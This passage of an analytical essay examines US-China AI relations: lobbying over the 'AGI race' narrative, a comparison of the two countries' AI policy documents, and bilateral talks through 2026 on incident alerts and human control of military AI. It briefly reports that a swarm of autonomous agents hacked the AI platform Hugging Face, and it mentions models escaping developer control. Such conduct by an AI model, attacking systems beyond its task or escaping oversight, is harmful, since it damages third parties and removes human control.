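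In their 2025 article in The Wire China, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke made the stronger claim that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match or outperform people at most intellectual tasks. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and that the government cared more about spreading AI through the economy. Meanwhile, American companies used the prospect of Chinese AGI to ask for new energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and the removal of state regulation.

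His 2026 paper with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, *When the Chips Are Down*, follows this lobbying over several years. Liu's companion article in Transformer gives many cases. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had launched a giant AGI project and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up, which one official decided was a sales pitch. In 2018, after news that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave Americans behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

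These cases show that companies found the story useful. They do not show that it was false or that the companies disbelieved it, and Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere. The companies do not even want the same policies. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported that Amodei thought selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", while Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, wanted more of the world to build on American technology. Export controls cost chipmakers sales, and Washington imposed them anyway. Biden's senior officials also talked about beating China in private conversations with reporters, where they had less need of a slogan. (Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for work at two of the think tanks that, by its account, shaped Biden's policy.)

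ÓhÉigeartaigh still thinks that Americans misunderstand China and that a more accurate picture would make cooperation easier, so in that respect this work extends the 2020 thesis rather than replacing it. But he now has a reason why the misunderstanding lasts. A scholar can correct a mistranslation once, because no lobby defends it, but a company that gains from a false belief can keep repeating it and pay for advertisements and election campaigns. Better information might still help the officials who hear the lobbying, since most of them do not profit from it. They would need advisers on China who are independent of the companies, and rules requiring disclosure of who pays for what. The 2020 paper's recommendations concern academics and include neither of these measures.

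The 2020 paper described misunderstandings on both sides, whereas the work since 2023 mostly blames Americans. American rhetoric does affect China, though. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the US released its AI Action Plan in 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

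### Whether the race is real

Many experts reject the idea that companies invented the race. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two races that nobody properly controls, one between companies and one between superpowers. In *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, Kyle Chan calls AI "a contest between nations over global power and influence". VandeHei thinks both governments agree that the country with the most powerful AI will set global standards and gain an economic and military advantage. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make the world more stable.

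Some of this disagreement is about what "race" means. In April 2026, Kyle Chan (2026) also told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. A country can compete hard over chips, exports and military technology without trying to be the first to build a superhuman machine. It is therefore easy to show that the United States and China are competing, but that does not settle whether ÓhÉigeartaigh and Loke were right.

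Their claim still fits the Chinese government fairly well in late 2026. The five-year plan released in March mentions AI 52 times, by VandeHei's count, and the official target is to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. According to Transformer, the plan says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state project would need. In October Rendall and colleagues concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

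The claim fits Chinese companies much less well. Thompson reports that a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. Several companies also want recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In March, Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's model, told officials and investors to expect "self-evolution" to dominate the field in the coming year (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI’s holy grail*). In September, researchers from Chinese universities and technology companies published a report on how AI might reach recursive self-improvement in five stages (CNA, 2026, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*). In November, Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai,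 regards self-improvement as a critical path to AGI but also warns of its risks.

"China is not racing towards AGI" was therefore a reasonable summary in 2025, but it is now too simple. The state has no crash programme, but leading companies say openly that they are pursuing AGI. These companies may still see AGI differently from their American rivals. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that they have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers, who can leave the hard safety problems to the Americans and build on the results.

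It is also unclear how far the Chinese government has chosen its present course. Chinese companies have less money and fewer advanced chips than American ones, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that betting everything on AGI would make little sense for them. This makes it hard to tell whether China does not want to race or lacks the means to. Even an American official who understood Chinese policy in 2026 perfectly would not know what Beijing would do if it had enough chips.

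## What policy documents and US-China talks show

The explanations lead to different expectations about when governments will agree, and on what. If misunderstanding is the main barrier, the two sides should come closer as their officials meet more often and learn about each other. If the main barrier is opposed values, narrow safety problems such as AI-assisted cyberattacks should be easier to settle than free speech or protection from the police. If it is rival interests, agreement is likely only where neither government gives up an advantage, or where each can check that the other complies. If company lobbying matters most, any agreement should place very little burden on the companies.

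These predictions largely overlap: on any of them, a hotline for accidents would come before a treaty on censorship. The most informative cases are therefore those where the predictions differ, such as when two governments understand each other well and still refuse to cooperate, or when talks stop and restart although neither side's values have changed.

### The same risks in two languages

The 2020 paper asked researchers to check the evidence for supposed differences between China and the West. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, did this for China and the United States. Their team included Jeffrey Ding, whose translations the 2020 paper had praised. They read 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in the original languages. They took 430 passages from these (241 Chinese, 189 American)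 and labelled each by the risk or policy it covered.

They then rated how far the two countries' documents overlapped on each subject. Overlap was strong if most or all of the material showed the same understanding, moderate if there was some common ground but also key differences, and weak if most of the material pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
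| **Strong** | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and others |
| **Moderate** | Lack of robustness; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| **Weak** | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

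The two countries agree more about AI's risks than about how to address them. Agreement is weak on liability and information disclosure, both of which can be expensive for companies. This roughly fits the view that interests or lobbying block cooperation. But differences between the two legal systems could produce the same pattern, and agreement is stronger on licensing, which also burdens companies.

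The ratings fit the values explanation less well. If differing values were the obstacle, dangerous capabilities should have been an easier subject than bias, because bias is a matter of rights, while neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons. Yet the two subjects got the same moderate rating, and documents from both countries mention discrimination by ethnicity, sex and religion.

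The details explain why that rating was only moderate. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined the danger as the help a model might give a weapon-maker beyond what the internet already offers. CAICT, a think tank linked to the Chinese government, also tested models for hazardous chemicals, but as a matter of "content security", in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to discuss chemicals, whereas the American concern was how much it could help someone who got past its refusals. An official who saw only the heading "chemical risks" could easily think the tests were equivalent. Dialogue between specialists could correct that misunderstanding, so the study supports the 2020 paper on this point. American documents also discussed AI that manipulates people or escapes human control much more than Chinese ones did.

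Privacy was the only risk with weak overlap. This is only limited evidence against the 2020 paper, which used privacy as its example of an exaggerated difference. Siddiqui and colleagues discuss only the subjects with strong or moderate overlap, so they do not explain how the countries differ on privacy. In 2024 China had a general national privacy law and the United States had none, so the documents would have differed even if China was the stricter of the two towards companies. The study also leaves out Europe, whose rules for companies are closer to China's.

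The study has other limits. Two of the researchers rated each overlap separately and settled disagreements by discussion, but the team did not calculate how often they agreed, so it is hard to know how easily a "moderate" rating could have been "weak". The team collected the documents in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American passages come from nine executive-branch documents, above all Biden's order, which President Trump has since revoked. The Chinese documents include two draft laws by scholars and 13 company documents, compared with three company documents on the American side. The team compared wording rather than practice, so a shared sentence about transparency may hide the kind of difference that earlier comparisons found behind the word "fairness".

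The strong ratings also poorly predicted what the governments agreed on. Their later bilateral understandings concern nuclear weapons, military decisions and AI incidents, not reliability or transparency for users. This makes sense, because a country can make its own chatbots reliable without help, but it needs the other side's cooperation to avoid an accidental war.

### From Bletchley to Lima, 2023 and 2024

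In November 2023 the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, which acknowledged risks to human rights, privacy and fairness as well as possible catastrophes from misuse or loss of control. In 2024 China co-sponsored an American-led resolution at the UN General Assembly on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. Opposed values did not prevent either agreement, but both texts are general and non-binding. China did not join the governments' statement at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the companies' pledges there.

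The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results of the bilateral talks as modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch. Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

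The mismatch may have reflected different ideas of what the meeting was for. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the dialogue partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, whereas the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Two governments can correct a misunderstanding like this by agreeing on an agenda and a guest list, but it probably was not the main problem. After the meeting, the Americans publicly complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions on their AI industry, and each side understood the other's complaint well enough.

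Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries until 2026, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The statement covers only that decision, so a general could use AI to analyse a missile warning without breaking it, even if a faulty analysis led a human to make the wrong decision. A paper from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy argues that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic and that both sides should also consider its possible benefits.

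The Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons is consistent with almost every theory of what blocks cooperation. Its subject is narrow enough for people with different values to agree on, and neither government would gain much by letting a machine start a nuclear war. The presidents could also make the statement without a way to verify it, probably because each already had good reason to keep the decision in human hands.

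### The gap, and the return to talks in 2026

The official AI dialogue then stopped for more than two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls this remarkable given how fast the technology was moving. Neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department's position on emerging technology survived the change of American government. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, and describes the team as "far more laissez-faire" and not particularly interested. Vice President JD Vance declared that the AI future would "not be won by hand-wringing about safety".

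On this evidence, the new administration just cared less about the risks, which none of the explanations in the 2020 paper covers very well. It is hard to blame the change on a misreading of China or on a clash between Chinese and American values.

By the same account, Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic, brought Washington back after its debut alarmed both governments. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would work out a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state actors. Bessent also called it "of utmost importance" to stay ahead of China, and thought Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United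 States was ahead. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the two leading AI powers needed to work together, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026).

Relations over AI got worse before the next meeting. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, a technique called distillation. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China called the charge "groundless". Yet on 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries set up a system to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok reported.

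Trump and Xi accepted the idea within days, during Xi's state visit to Washington. The official Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a regular AI dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American fact sheet lists the same two results but uses a different name for the technology. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The Chinese list calls it AI throughout. The difference in names is probably harmless, but the American fact sheet also leaves "incident" undefined, which matters much more. An American official might want to hear about any model that escapes its developer's control, while a Chinese official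 might report only an attack that has crossed the border.

Bessent expected the next talks, planned for November, to cover methods of testing advanced models before release. But in the week that Trump flew to Shenzhen for a third meeting with Xi, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the big disputes over chips and export controls remained.

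Bessent described a seemingly larger agreement. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But as he spoke, he went from "any military decisions" to "no major military operation". The second wording would leave out a drone picking a single target.

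China's official report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), is more modest. In it, Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, but the report does not mention a military agreement. Chinese officials may have left it out, or Bessent may have mistaken a general remark for a firm commitment. In the second case, a misunderstanding would have produced the appearance of agreement, the reverse of the concern in the 2020 paper. A written text would settle the matter, but neither account mentions one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

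### The reasons officials gave

Officials do talk about misunderstanding. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Another paper from the Tsinghua Center for International Security and Strategy warns that governments which already distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

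In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might well have suspected the American government. That misunderstanding would have been dangerous, but it would have been about an event, and a phone call could have corrected it in an hour without changing what either country believes about the other's values and aims.

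Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre, told Lim and Kok that the alert system requires only an acceptance that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust beforehand. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, thought the substance would come "only after mutual trust is built". Events so far are consistent with both views. The governments did not need much trust to begin, since they set up a channel less than three weeks after the distillation accusations. But they have not publicly agreed on anything that would require either to rely heavily on the other's word.

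Officials gave almost no reasons based on values. The closest to an objection of principle came from Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, who wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This dispute is about who should have authority over AI, and it would also divide Washington from many European governments. Trump had given a more practical reason in September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Both his principles and his interests give him reason to refuse, so his refusals cannot show which matters more.

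The fact that values go unmentioned is only weak evidence that they are unimportant. Diplomats may keep censorship and surveillance off the agenda because they already know they would not reach agreement. In that case, differences over values have still limited what the talks cover.

Conflicting interests come up often. Bessent told his New York audience that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide", and later said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Beijing objects to measures that could stop China from catching up. The two countries' interests conflict most clearly over the chip controls.

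The distillation dispute is harder to classify. If the Chinese companies did what the American agencies allege, the resulting mistrust is well founded. Otherwise, it comes from a false belief or from a charge that suits American companies. Outsiders would see the same accusation and denial in all three cases.

Officials hardly mention verification, and none of the announced agreements includes inspections. Their absence makes sense for the alert channel, since a country that learns of a runaway program usually has its own reasons to warn the other, although it may hesitate if a warning would reveal a secret project. The absence is more worrying for military AI, because the speed of automated weapons gives each side a motive to cheat, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer approved a strike. Someone who explains everything by interests would expect a promise about military AI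 to be either vague or unreliable, and Bessent's version is vague.

Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that the alert system lacks private-sector involvement. This is a serious gap, because companies such as OpenAI would often be the first to know that a model had escaped. The gap gives some support to the lobbying explanation, since the governments may have wanted to spare the companies a duty to report. But they may simply have started with the part they could arrange themselves.

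The timing of the talks distinguishes the explanations better than their content does. Scientists from both countries met throughout the gap, neither political system changed much, and verification had not become easy. The main change that officials described was a new danger, which made talking more worthwhile to both governments. This favours the interests explanation. The change could also be called the correction of a mistake, since Trump's team had underestimated what AI could do, but the mistake was about the technology, and the team learned of it from Anthropic's model rather than from cross-cultural dialogue.

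The alert channel could eventually be a harder test, because earlier lines of communication failed when the two countries most needed them. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, public statements still did not explain who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).
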